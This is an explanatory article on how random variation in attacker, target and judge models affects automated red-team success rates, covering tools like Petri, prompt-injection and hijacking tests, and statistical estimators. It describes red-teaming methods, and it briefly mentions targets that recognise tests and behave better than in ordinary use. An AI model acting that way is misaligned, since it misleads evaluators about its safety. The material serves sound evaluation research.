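# How reliable automated red-team results are when the attacking agents are themselves random

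## What an automated red-team run is and why two runs differ

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to learn where it fails. With AI systems, this usually means trying to get a language model to do something its developer wants it to refuse or avoid, such as helping with a crime or deceiving a user. In automated red teaming, a second AI system, the attacker, writes messages to the system under test, the target. A judge, which can be a model, a program or a person, decides whether the attack worked. Each attempt starts from a scenario, meaning one harmful goal or test situation. Results are usually reported as the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counted as successful. Attacker, target and judge all behave partly at random, so running the same evaluation twice can give different success rates.

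Red teaming began with human testers who talked to a model and wrote down what went wrong, which produced mostly lists of weaknesses. From 2022 researchers also had language models write the attacks, which made it practical to run thousands of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how red teaming has moved from qualitative findings towards success rates, which developers then compare across systems. The latest attackers are agents, which are models that plan, use tools and adapt over many turns. Anthropic used such agents to examine its Claude 4 models, and in October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source tool of this kind, with a pilot that covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company has run the tool on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands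 Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May that Anthropic had handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, along with the release of version 3.0.

### One run from start to finish

Petri tests for a wider range of misbehaviour than the classic attack, in which a user tries to talk a model out of a refusal, but it uses the same loop. Its documentation calls the attacker the "auditor" and the scenarios "seed instructions". These seeds are short texts in plain English, unrelated to the seeds used by random-number generators. Petri comes with more than 170 of them, according to its home page, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. In one, the running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the attacker plays a user near the start of a manic episode to test whether the target will go along with the user's destructive plans.

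The attacker receives that short text as its task and makes a plan. It writes a system message for the target (the standing instructions that a deployed model gets from whoever runs it), declares any tools the story needs, and sends an opening message. In this example, the attacker writes as someone who has been awake for two days and wants to spend their savings on a sudden trip. When the target calls a tool, the attacker makes up the result and no real code runs. The target sees the system message, the conversation and the tools, but not the scenario text or the attacker's reasoning. After each reply, the attacker writes the next message or invents the next tool result. This continues until the attacker ends the conversation or reaches the turn limit, which is 30 by default.

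Petri's attacker can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach from there. The rollback removes the discarded branch from the target's context but not from the attacker's. The manic-episode scenario encourages the attacker to roll back freely whenever the target declines or gives a lukewarm reply.

At the end, the judge reads the whole transcript, including discarded branches, and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of 38 built-in dimensions, with reasons that cite numbered messages. For the manic-episode scenario, Meridian Labs lists typical scores of 6 for unprompted sycophancy, 4 for concerning behaviour and 1 for awareness of being tested. A few dimensions grade the audit itself, such as whether the attacker set up a coherent situation or got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to look at these first, because the target's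 scores from a failed audit are noise. To get an attack success rate from Petri, a user has to choose the score at which an attack counts as a success, and the rate depends on that choice.

### Where chance enters

Some of the chance enters before the attack starts, in the choice of scenarios. Any library of scenarios is a sample of everything that could have been tested, and a different sample would give different average scores. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 scenarios to the original 111 and warns that absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could plausibly bring out a given behaviour, a proportion it calls largely arbitrary.

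The phrasing of a scenario can also affect the result. The developers of Petri 2.0 rewrote existing scenarios because vague ones had led the attacker to fill in implausible details. On Claude models, the rewritten texts alone reduced the targets' awareness of being tested by a median of 21.7%. The rewrites also added background and moved some temptations later in the conversation, so a pure paraphrase might well have a smaller effect. Wording can also change without anyone editing it. The prompt template of the Llama 3.2 models inserts the current date, so a test that runs past midnight sends the model a different text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this alone made outputs diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts where they would otherwise have agreed, and that the divergence looked exactly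 like a hardware fault.

The attacker then writes its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a random draw picks one. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draw ranges, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token. The attacker seed is the random state behind these draws, with the attacker's model and instructions held fixed. Its effect can be large. In *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, a write-up from the MATS research programme, the researchers ran Petri 3.0 five times on each of 16 scenarios about code sabotage. The attacker invented a new setting every time, and the target's task, the opportunity for sabotage and the amount of probing all varied. The researchers concluded that the five repeats were more like five separate audits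 on one topic. When they instead gave the attacker a detailed plan of the files, tools and user, the repeats became comparable, and the remaining differences came mainly from the target taking different paths. The researchers judged this by examining the audits and did not quantify it.

The target also draws its tokens at random (target sampling), so it can refuse an attack in one run and comply with the same text in the next. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* explains how to set temperature separately for each role. In the Petri 2.0 tests, every target ran at its default settings, so a second pass would have produced different replies.

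The judge is usually a language model as well, and it may give different scores if it scores the same transcript twice. Scores from a different judge model may differ from the first judge's more consistently. Meridian Labs warns that weak judges can give scores noisy enough to hide real differences between targets. Petri users can rescore saved transcripts without rerunning the attack, which makes the judge the easiest source of variation to study on its own.

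Even with every temperature set to 0, the three models can give different outputs for the same input because of the hardware and software that serve them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines, describes a test in which one model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 gave it as New York City.

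The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the last digits of the sum. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many other customers are active, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. When two tokens are almost tied, the last digits determine which one is chosen. With software that used the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The type of chip also matters, as Cooper and colleagues showed, because different chips use different routines for the same multiplication. The number format matters too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), accuracy at temperature 0 was unstable across 12 combinations of chips and batch sizes with a common 16-bit format, but nearly constant with 32-bit numbers.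 A tester who reaches the target through a provider's public interface can't control any of these factors.

### Why small differences grow

A difference in the last digit of a sum is often too small to matter in a safety test with one prompt and one reply, but it can matter in an adaptive attack, because each reply becomes part of the attacker's next input. Suppose the target answers the manic-episode opening firmly in one run and half-heartedly in another. The attacker rolls back and tries something else after the firm answer, but presses on after the half-hearted one. The two conversations differ from the second turn on, and every later message depends on all the text before it.

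The closest measurements of this effect come from coding agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at fixing real software bugs and looked for the first token at which repeated attempts at the same bug differed. That token nearly always came within the first 1% of the attempt. For one model, the median was the 5th token at its normal temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. Removing the deliberate randomness therefore delayed the split but did not prevent it or make the final scores any steadier.

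For example, at temperature 0 another of the tested models, Qwen3-32B, began two attempts with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug. The attempts split at the 94th token, where one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first, the model then searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

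Runs can diverge more on longer tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, scores varied most between runs on tasks that involved several applications and least on simple tasks in one. The researchers attribute this to decision points, each of which gives runs another chance to diverge. Neither study involved attackers, but it seems fair to extend the findings to red teaming, since a red-team conversation has the same structure and involves two models making choices.

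Scores vary less than transcripts, though. The coding attempts diverged almost at once, but the share of 500 bugs that an agent fixed moved by only 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten runs. Some bugs were easy whichever path the agent took, others were too hard on any path, and changes in the results for the rest partly cancelled out. Similarly, a target that refuses a request however the attacker phrases it will get the same score from two very different conversations. Rollback probably also makes scores somewhat more stable, since one unlucky refusal no longer ends the attack. The main concern is scenarios where the target could either refuse or comply.

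### The basic quantities

An attacker that tries ten scenarios once each and succeeds on three has an attack success rate of 30%. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how attempts are counted. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of working, and a scenario counts as a success when any of five attempts works, the same attacker has an expected success rate of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, against the same target.

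Variance measures how widely results scatter around their mean. Say five runs give rates of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40%. The mean is 30%, and the squared distances from it are 100, 25, 0, 25 and 100. They add up to 250, and dividing by four (one less than the number of runs) gives a variance of 62.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 7.9 percentage points.

The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate. Here it measures how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the whole set of five runs, and it equals 7.9 divided by the square root of 5, or 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean when there are many runs, but about 2.8 when there are only five, so this interval goes from about 20% to 40%.

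For yes-or-no outcomes, the standard error can be estimated from a single run. With a success rate p over N attempts, it is √(p(1 − p)/N), which gives 4.6 percentage points for a 30% success rate over 100 attempts. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula for agent tests. But the formula assumes that attempts are independent, and if the 100 attempts are ten on each of ten scenarios, they are not, because all ten attempts on an easy scenario tend to succeed.

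The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how similar the results are when the same scenario is repeated. It is the variance between scenarios divided by the total variance, which also includes variance between repeats. Suppose there are four scenarios with ten attempts each and an overall success rate of 50%. If the attack always works on two scenarios and never on the other two, the ICC is 1, and repeating a scenario adds no information. If it works half the time on all four, the ICC is 0, and whether any single attempt succeeds is a matter of chance. Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that both answer 73% of questions correctly but have ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. The first agent is more consistent in which questions it gets right.

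With ten attempts on each of ten scenarios, an ICC of 0.5 raises the standard error from 4.6 points to 10.7 if the aim is to estimate the success rate for scenarios of that kind in general. A low ICC can mean either that behaviour is erratic or that the scenarios are all about equally hard. For example, an attack that works 1% of the time on every scenario has an ICC of 0 and a very steady success rate. The ICC also combines variation from the attacker, target and judge across repeats. Generalizability theory provides a fuller model of the variance that can separate them.

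### Reliability and validity

All of these quantities describe reliability, which is whether a repeat of the evaluation would give a similar result. Validity is whether the score measures safety at all. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining unsafe behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Two testers would get the same count from the same responses, but the count would not measure safety. Validity problems in real evaluations are less obvious. A target that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, and if it does so every time, repeated runs will give similar scores that make it look too safe. Such problems are Chouldechova and colleagues' main concern about published success rates, and confidence intervals do not fix them.

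The following sections are mostly about reliability, which repeated runs can measure. Even a large evaluation may contain no repeats. In the Petri 2.0 tests, Anthropic had two attacker models each run all 181 scenarios once against every target, and three judges each scored every transcript once, giving 1,086 scores per target. These scores measure how much the judges disagreed and how much the two attackers' results differed. But no attacker ran the same scenario against the same target twice, so the scores can't be used to estimate how much of the difference between attackers would have reversed in a second run.

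## Choosing what the verdict is about

One set of red-team results can yield several different figures, and a verdict has to rest on one of them. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts on each of 20 scenarios and succeeds in 30 of the 200 attempts, an average success rate of 15% per attempt. The successes fall in 8 scenarios, so 40% of scenarios have at least one success in ten attempts. The transcripts show that the successes exploit five distinct weaknesses. The tester should choose which figure to use before planning the runs, since each varies by a different amount when someone repeats the evaluation.

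The average rate per attempt is how often an attack of this kind works when someone tries it once. It is useful for comparing two versions of a model and for forecasting total harm when many people make one attempt each. At a rate of 15%, about 150 out of a thousand such people would succeed.

The chance of at least one success in k attempts matters more when a single attacker can keep trying and one success is enough to cause the harm, as with data theft. The tester should then set k to the number of attempts a real attacker could make before running out of money or before the provider closed the account.

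The list of weaknesses is for the people who fix the target. One confirmed example is enough to put a weakness on the list, whatever its success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues call this using red teaming as an existence proof, and exempt it from their criticism of success rates. The list also helps a developer decide when to stop testing, provided the developer can estimate how much is still missing from it.

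A defence can do well on one of these quantities and poorly on another. *AutoPI* (2026) examines defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. PI-Guard lowered the success rate more than the other defences but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. The same is true of attackers. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the test system in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in only 56%. But GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs, so it is the better choice for building a list.

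### What a success rate estimates

People who cite a success rate from past attempts usually want to say something about attempts nobody has made yet. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial, where the survival rate among the trial's patients estimates the rate for everyone with the disease. They argue that an attack success rate likewise estimates a population quantity, which they call the attack success probability.

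A threat model defines that quantity. It specifies which replies count as undesirable, the distribution of harmful goals from which the scenarios come, and the conditions under which the attacker works, such as its resources and its access to the target. The tester also needs a rule for turning the results of several attempts into one result per goal. (Whether the scenarios stand for a wider population or are the only ones of interest also affects the uncertainty, and generalizability theory handles this by treating facets as random or fixed.)

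Attack success rates can be much higher when the attacker develops new attacks for the target model instead of reusing known ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes prompt-injection tests on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest of them succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks that the team had set aside.

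Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two population quantities are worth comparing. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate would fail this condition. The second is that each observed rate validly measures its population quantity.

Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 paper that compared two attack methods on the same Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method that scored 89%, the researchers drew 392 replies to each harmful request, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the other method, they drew one reply per request. Even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

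Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of that study to find out how much of the advantage came from how successes were counted. They used the same 100 harmful prompts and drew 49 replies to each prompt at each setting. On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the average chance that a single reply succeeded was about 20% at every setting except the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature.

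The results for individual prompts explain this. A higher temperature made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it raised others' chances from practically zero to slightly above zero. The average hardly changed, but the best-of-49 figure rose because a prompt with a 3% chance per try has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries. On the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, the single-reply rate rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings themselves had some effect there.

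The same problem affects claims that a new attack method is powerful. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from another study, sent each one unmodified to the 7-billion-parameter model 50 times, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of that study's 17 attack methods had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but plain repetition clearly accounts for much of such scores.

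Measurement validity can fail even when the definitions match. Ten of those 160 prompts concern political activities that OpenAI's usage policy forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues compared them with the policy and found that complying would clearly break it in one case, might break it in seven, and clearly would not in two. A high success rate on these prompts is therefore weak evidence about safety.

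Judges cause a less visible problem. If the true success rate is a, the judge reports on average

a × (share of real successes it catches) + (1 − a) × (share of failures it wrongly flags).

Suppose two targets both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first target, the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones, which gives a reported rate of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives 46%. The first target looks 14 points worse even though the two are equally safe.

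More data would not remove the false difference. With a million attempts, the reported rates would settle at 60% and 46%, and the difference would look certain. To correct it, the tester has to measure the judge's errors separately for each target, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

### At least one success in k attempts

For k independent attempts on a scenario, each with success chance p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The figure for a whole evaluation is the average of this chance over the scenarios, so it depends on how p is spread across scenarios as well as on its mean.

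If every scenario has a 2% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each will succeed at least once in 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, of them. If instead a tenth of the scenarios have a 20% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 2%, but 100 attempts will break almost all of the vulnerable tenth and nothing else, which is about 10% of scenarios. An average rate of 2% per attempt is therefore compatible with any result from 2%, if the attack always works on one scenario in 50 and never on the others, to 87%, if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. Putting the average into the formula always gives 87%, so it overstates the risk whenever scenarios differ.

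CAISI tried each attack 25 times on five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, all 25 would fail less than once in a billion times. So the remaining 20% must come from cases in which the agent resisted almost every time. CAISI also recommends reporting each task separately, because the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, and their success rates differed widely.

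A report should also state whether the attacker resends the same text or writes a new one for each try. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and sent each one 50 times, word for word, to a target that also ran on GPT-4o. Many attacks had success rates close to zero, and a smaller group worked fairly often. With a single try, some of the weak attacks would have counted as successes and some of the strong ones as failures. Repeating a fixed text captures the randomness in the target's sampling and in the judge. If the attacker writes a new text each time, the results also depend on the attacker seed, and the chance of at least one success may be quite different.

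False alarms also build up with repetition. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, then 100 attempts against a target that never misbehaves will produce at least one flag in 63% of scenarios. Real judges can be worse. In *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), two judge models scored the same replies, and one flagged 4.4% of them while the other flagged 0.3%. In a blind check of 500 replies from one target, human readers agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Anyone who reports whether any of many attempts succeeded should therefore have a person or a second judge confirm the successes, at least in scenarios with only one success.

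### Predicting many attempts from few

A tester who has made n attempts on a scenario, with c successes, can estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for any k up to n, without fitting a model. The estimate is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n include at least one success, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in ten attempts, the estimate for five attempts is 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 67%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

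This shortcut doesn't work when k is larger than n, and the observed rates become badly misleading. A scenario with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt will show no successes in 100 attempts about 61% of the time. The tester would then estimate the chance of success as zero, although 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one.

The chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts depends mostly on these scenarios, where a single attempt rarely succeeds. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why. For any one scenario, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many scenarios can shrink much more slowly, because a few scenarios have such tiny success chances that even a long run of attempts will probably fail. They confirmed both patterns in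 attack data on 159 harmful prompts. To forecast the result of many attempts, a tester therefore needs to estimate how many scenarios have success chances near zero.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method for this called SABER. It assumes that the success chances of the scenarios follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The tester makes n attempts on every scenario, counts the successes in each, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. For a large number of attempts N, the share of scenarios that are still unbroken is then roughly proportional to N^(−α). A small α means that many scenarios have chances near zero, so the unbroken share falls slowly. The version that worked best starts from the observed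 result at n attempts:

success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α

For example, if α is 0.4 and attackers have broken 80% of scenarios after 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.4, or 92%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attackers, two targets and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for using the observed rates directly. Its largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. They also found that the ranking of attackers can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th.

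The forecast applies only to the scenarios, attacker, target and judge that produced the data. It also relies on the shape of the beta distribution near zero, where there is the least evidence. A beta distribution gives every scenario some chance of failing, so the forecast always climbs towards 100% eventually. It would keep rising in the example above, where 90% of the scenarios are immune and the true figure stays at 10%.

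Biroli disputes the beta assumption for very large numbers of attempts. Using another kind of attack on two small open models, Biroli fitted several formulas to the first 100 attempts per prompt and compared their forecasts with the results after 10,000 attempts. The beta forecast of the share of prompts still unbroken was typically off by a factor of about 1.7 for one model and 1.9 for the other. A formula based on a different distribution was off by about 1.2 for both. On one of the models, the two formulas were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. SABER therefore seems reasonable for extrapolating to ten times as many attempts, as in Feng and colleagues' tests, but not to 100 times as many.

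Both methods also assume independent attempts, so neither suits an attacker that learns from its failures. An agent like Petri's adapts within a conversation but starts afresh in the next one, so a tester could still apply them by counting each whole conversation as one attempt.

A company about to release a model may instead want to forecast the chance that something goes wrong at least once among millions of different requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from the worst requests in a small test set. They measure the probability that each request produces the bad behaviour, take the ten highest values, and transform them so that they should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. They then extend the line to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. In their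 misuse tests, forecasts from 900 requests of the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

The forecast is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to check compliance with a limit of, say, 5%. It depends on just ten requests, so a different test set could change it considerably. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as those the released model will receive.

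### Estimating what the list is missing

The length of a list of weaknesses partly reflects how long the tester kept looking. Ecologists surveying the species in a forest have the same problem, and they solve it by looking at the rarest finds. If many species turned up only once, the survey has probably missed others, whereas few are probably left to discover if most turned up many times. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted applied this reasoning to Shakespeare, treating his known works as the survey and his words as the species.

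The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the share of observations so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. *STADS* (2018) applies the method to software testing. When each red-team run can reveal several weaknesses, the same method estimates the expected number of new weaknesses in the next run. For example, if 20 runs have found 12 weaknesses, 6 of them in only one run, the expected number is about 6/20, or 0.3.

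An estimate of the total number of weaknesses comes from a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, known as Chao1. With S weaknesses found, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, it is

S + f₁²/(2f₂).

In the example this gives 12 + 36/6 = 18, so about six weaknesses would still be missing.

Suppose there are N weaknesses, all equally easy to find, and each turns up λ times on average, with counts that follow the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. The expected number never seen is then Ne^(−λ), the expected number seen once is λNe^(−λ), and the expected number seen twice is (λ²/2)Ne^(−λ). The formula squares the number seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice, which gives Ne^(−λ), the number never seen. If some weaknesses are harder to find than others, the true number missing is larger than the formula gives. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound, and the 18 in the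 example means "probably at least 18".

With small counts, even the lower bound is unreliable. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a corrected version, S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which also works when nothing has turned up exactly twice and gives 15.75 for the example. Good-Turing estimates are also rough in small samples. *STADS* cites a result that their mean squared error is below 1/n for n observations, so the typical error with 100 observations is less than 10 percentage points. A guarantee that holds for any distribution is far weaker. Under the bound stated in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the 95% margin is about 52 points with 100 observations and about 5 points with 10,000.

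Both estimates assume that the runs are independent draws from the same process. An attacker that remembers its earlier findings and looks for new ones violates this. It will rarely find anything twice, so the estimates will be too high. A developer who patches the target between runs also violates the assumption. False alarms from the judge are another problem, because many will appear only once and look like rare weaknesses.

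The results also depend on when two findings count as the same weakness. Suppose a second reader of the 12 findings decides that two of the six seen only once are the same weakness. There are now 11 weaknesses, with four seen once and four seen twice, and the estimated total falls from 18 to 11 + 16/8 = 13. Testers should therefore write down the rule for merging findings before they count, and check how much the estimate changes under a stricter or looser rule.

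Even when these assumptions hold, the estimate covers only what the same attacker could find with the same instructions and scenarios. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* makes this point about its own estimates, which cover what one sampling process has yet to draw, not what is impossible for any process to find. This is a serious limitation in red teaming. CAISI's new attacks had a far higher success rate than the existing ones, and counting repeated findings from the old attacks could not have revealed that. If nearly every weakness on a list has turned up several times, it usually makes sense to try a different attacker next, because more runs of the same one would add little.

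Applications of these estimates to AI red teaming are hard to find. In conventional software testing, *STADS* treats bugs as species and uses Good-Turing to estimate the chance that the next test input reveals something new. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the idea to estimate how often machine-learning systems will meet conditions that their data barely covered. In the work closest to red teaming, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) study when a developer can stop testing an AI system and release it.

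Li and colleagues address a problem that arises when a tester checks the estimate after every session and stops as soon as it looks low enough. Because estimates fluctuate, the tester tends to stop when the estimate happens to be too low, and an ordinary confidence interval is no longer valid. They construct an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester looks, and explain it with an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new type of failure is already below some threshold, such as 10%. The gambler wins a little after each session without a new type and loses more after each session with one. Once the gambler's money has grown twentyfold, the tester can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below the threshold.

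Li and colleagues tried the method on nearly 5,000 recorded sessions of people working with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 types of failure. At the start, the chance that a session would show a new type was about 15%. Certifying that this chance had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Letting a language model label most of the sessions reduced the number of careful labels from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943, because the bound had to allow for labelling errors.

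These sessions came from ordinary users, not attackers. A red team could use the same method with its attacker's runs in place of user sessions, but the guarantee would cover only further runs of that attacker. The method also gives every type of failure equal weight, however much damage it does. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if a rare enough one could be arbitrarily bad.

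## Splitting the variance with generalizability theory

A tester who reports the average success rate still needs to know how much it would change if someone repeated the evaluation. The intraclass correlation treats all variation between repeats as one quantity, so the tester can't use it to decide whether to spend money on more attacker seeds, phrasings or replies from the target.

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, splits that variation into its sources. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced it in 1963, in *Theory of Generalizability*. Psychologists had mostly described a test score as a true value plus a single error, but Cronbach and his colleagues asked how well one observation represents all the observations that could have taken its place. A student's essay mark, for example, depends on which question was set and which examiner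 marked it. A red-team result similarly depends on the scenario, the phrasing and the attacker seed.

### The terms of the theory

The object of measurement is what the score is supposed to describe, normally the target in red teaming. The facets are the conditions that could have been different. The universe of generalization is all the conditions under which the tester wants the result to hold, and the object's average score across them is its universe score. In a 1965 paper, Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser called this average the ideal basis for decisions, which testers can only infer from the scores they have. In red teaming, it corresponds to Chouldechova and colleagues' attack success probability.

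The choice of what to measure can greatly change the reliability estimate. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nine benchmarks on which language models work through scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. On a scale where 1 means no measurement error, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models alone from the same data. If a scaffold happens to suit one model, the advantage is part of the combination's performance, but it is a source of error in measuring the model itself. A red-team tester likewise has to decide whether to measure the target model alone or together with its filters and system message.

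Two facets are crossed when every level of one is combined with every level of the other, as when a tester uses the same five versions of the attacker's general instructions on all scenarios. One facet is nested in another when each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. Rewordings of a scenario's text are nested in scenarios, because the third rewording of a fraud scenario does not correspond to the third rewording of a self-harm scenario.

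Attacker seeds can be either crossed with scenarios or nested within them. If the attacker generates one strategy per seed and uses it in every scenario, or if its developer trains it once per seed, then seeds are crossed with scenarios, and a good seed helps in all of them. If the attacker starts each scenario afresh, seed 7 in one scenario is unrelated to seed 7 in another, so seeds are in effect nested. The example below assumes crossed seeds.

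Facets can also be fixed or random. The Council of Europe's *Generalizability Theory* calls test items fixed if the tester is interested in those particular items, and random if they represent a much larger collection. In red-teaming, fifty known failures that a developer has promised to repair are a fixed set, while fifty scenarios that represent misuse in general are a random one.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-3, applies this distinction to AI testing. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions of that kind. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because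 they allow for the choice of questions, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, computed from the question scores, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

### A model for one target

Suppose a tester attacks a single target and uses one judge throughout. Write X for one result, which is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. It depends on the scenario h, the phrasing w, the attacker seed s and the run r:

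X(h,w,s,r) = μ + H(h) + W(w) + S(s) + HW(h,w) + HS(h,s) + e(h,w,s,r)

Here μ is the success rate over the whole universe. H(h) is how much easier or harder scenario h is than average, and W(w) and S(s) are the corresponding effects of the phrasing and the seed. HW and HS are the interactions of scenario with phrasing and with seed. For example, a seed might lead the attacker to an approach that works well in one scenario and badly in another without being better or worse overall.

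The residual e includes target sampling and everything else that differs between runs with the same settings, such as rounding on the servers and any inconsistency in the judge. It also includes effects specific to one combination of scenario, phrasing and seed. The model has no interaction between phrasing and seed, so it would need another term if some phrasings suited some seeds in every scenario.

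Each effect averages zero and has its own variance, called its variance component. If the effects are independent, the components add up to the total variance of a single result.

### From mean squares to components

Suppose attacks on a target have a mean success rate of 0.20, so a single yes-or-no result has a variance of 0.20 × 0.80, or 0.160. To find out where this variance comes from, the tester runs a pilot, called a G study, that crosses 20 scenarios with 4 phrasings and 5 attacker seeds. With one run for each combination, the pilot has 400 conversations.

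The tester first computes a mean square for each source of variation. For scenarios, this is the variance of the 20 scenario averages multiplied by 20, the number of results behind each average. If scenarios, phrasings and seeds made no difference at all, every mean square would come out near the residual variance. Real effects push it higher, by amounts that are known in advance from the design:

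expected mean square for scenarios = σ²(e) + 5σ²(hw) + 4σ²(hs) + 20σ²(h)

*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) lists such equations in a table, with the estimates that follow from them. The tester solves the equations from the bottom up, starting with the residual. The mean squares below give the example's variance components exactly, but estimates from a real pilot would have some sampling error.

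| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1.010 | (1.010 − 0.130 − 0.160 + 0.080) / 20 | 0.040 |
| Phrasing | 0.530 | (0.530 − 0.130) / 100 | 0.004 |
| Attacker seed | 0.640 | (0.640 − 0.160) / 80 | 0.006 |
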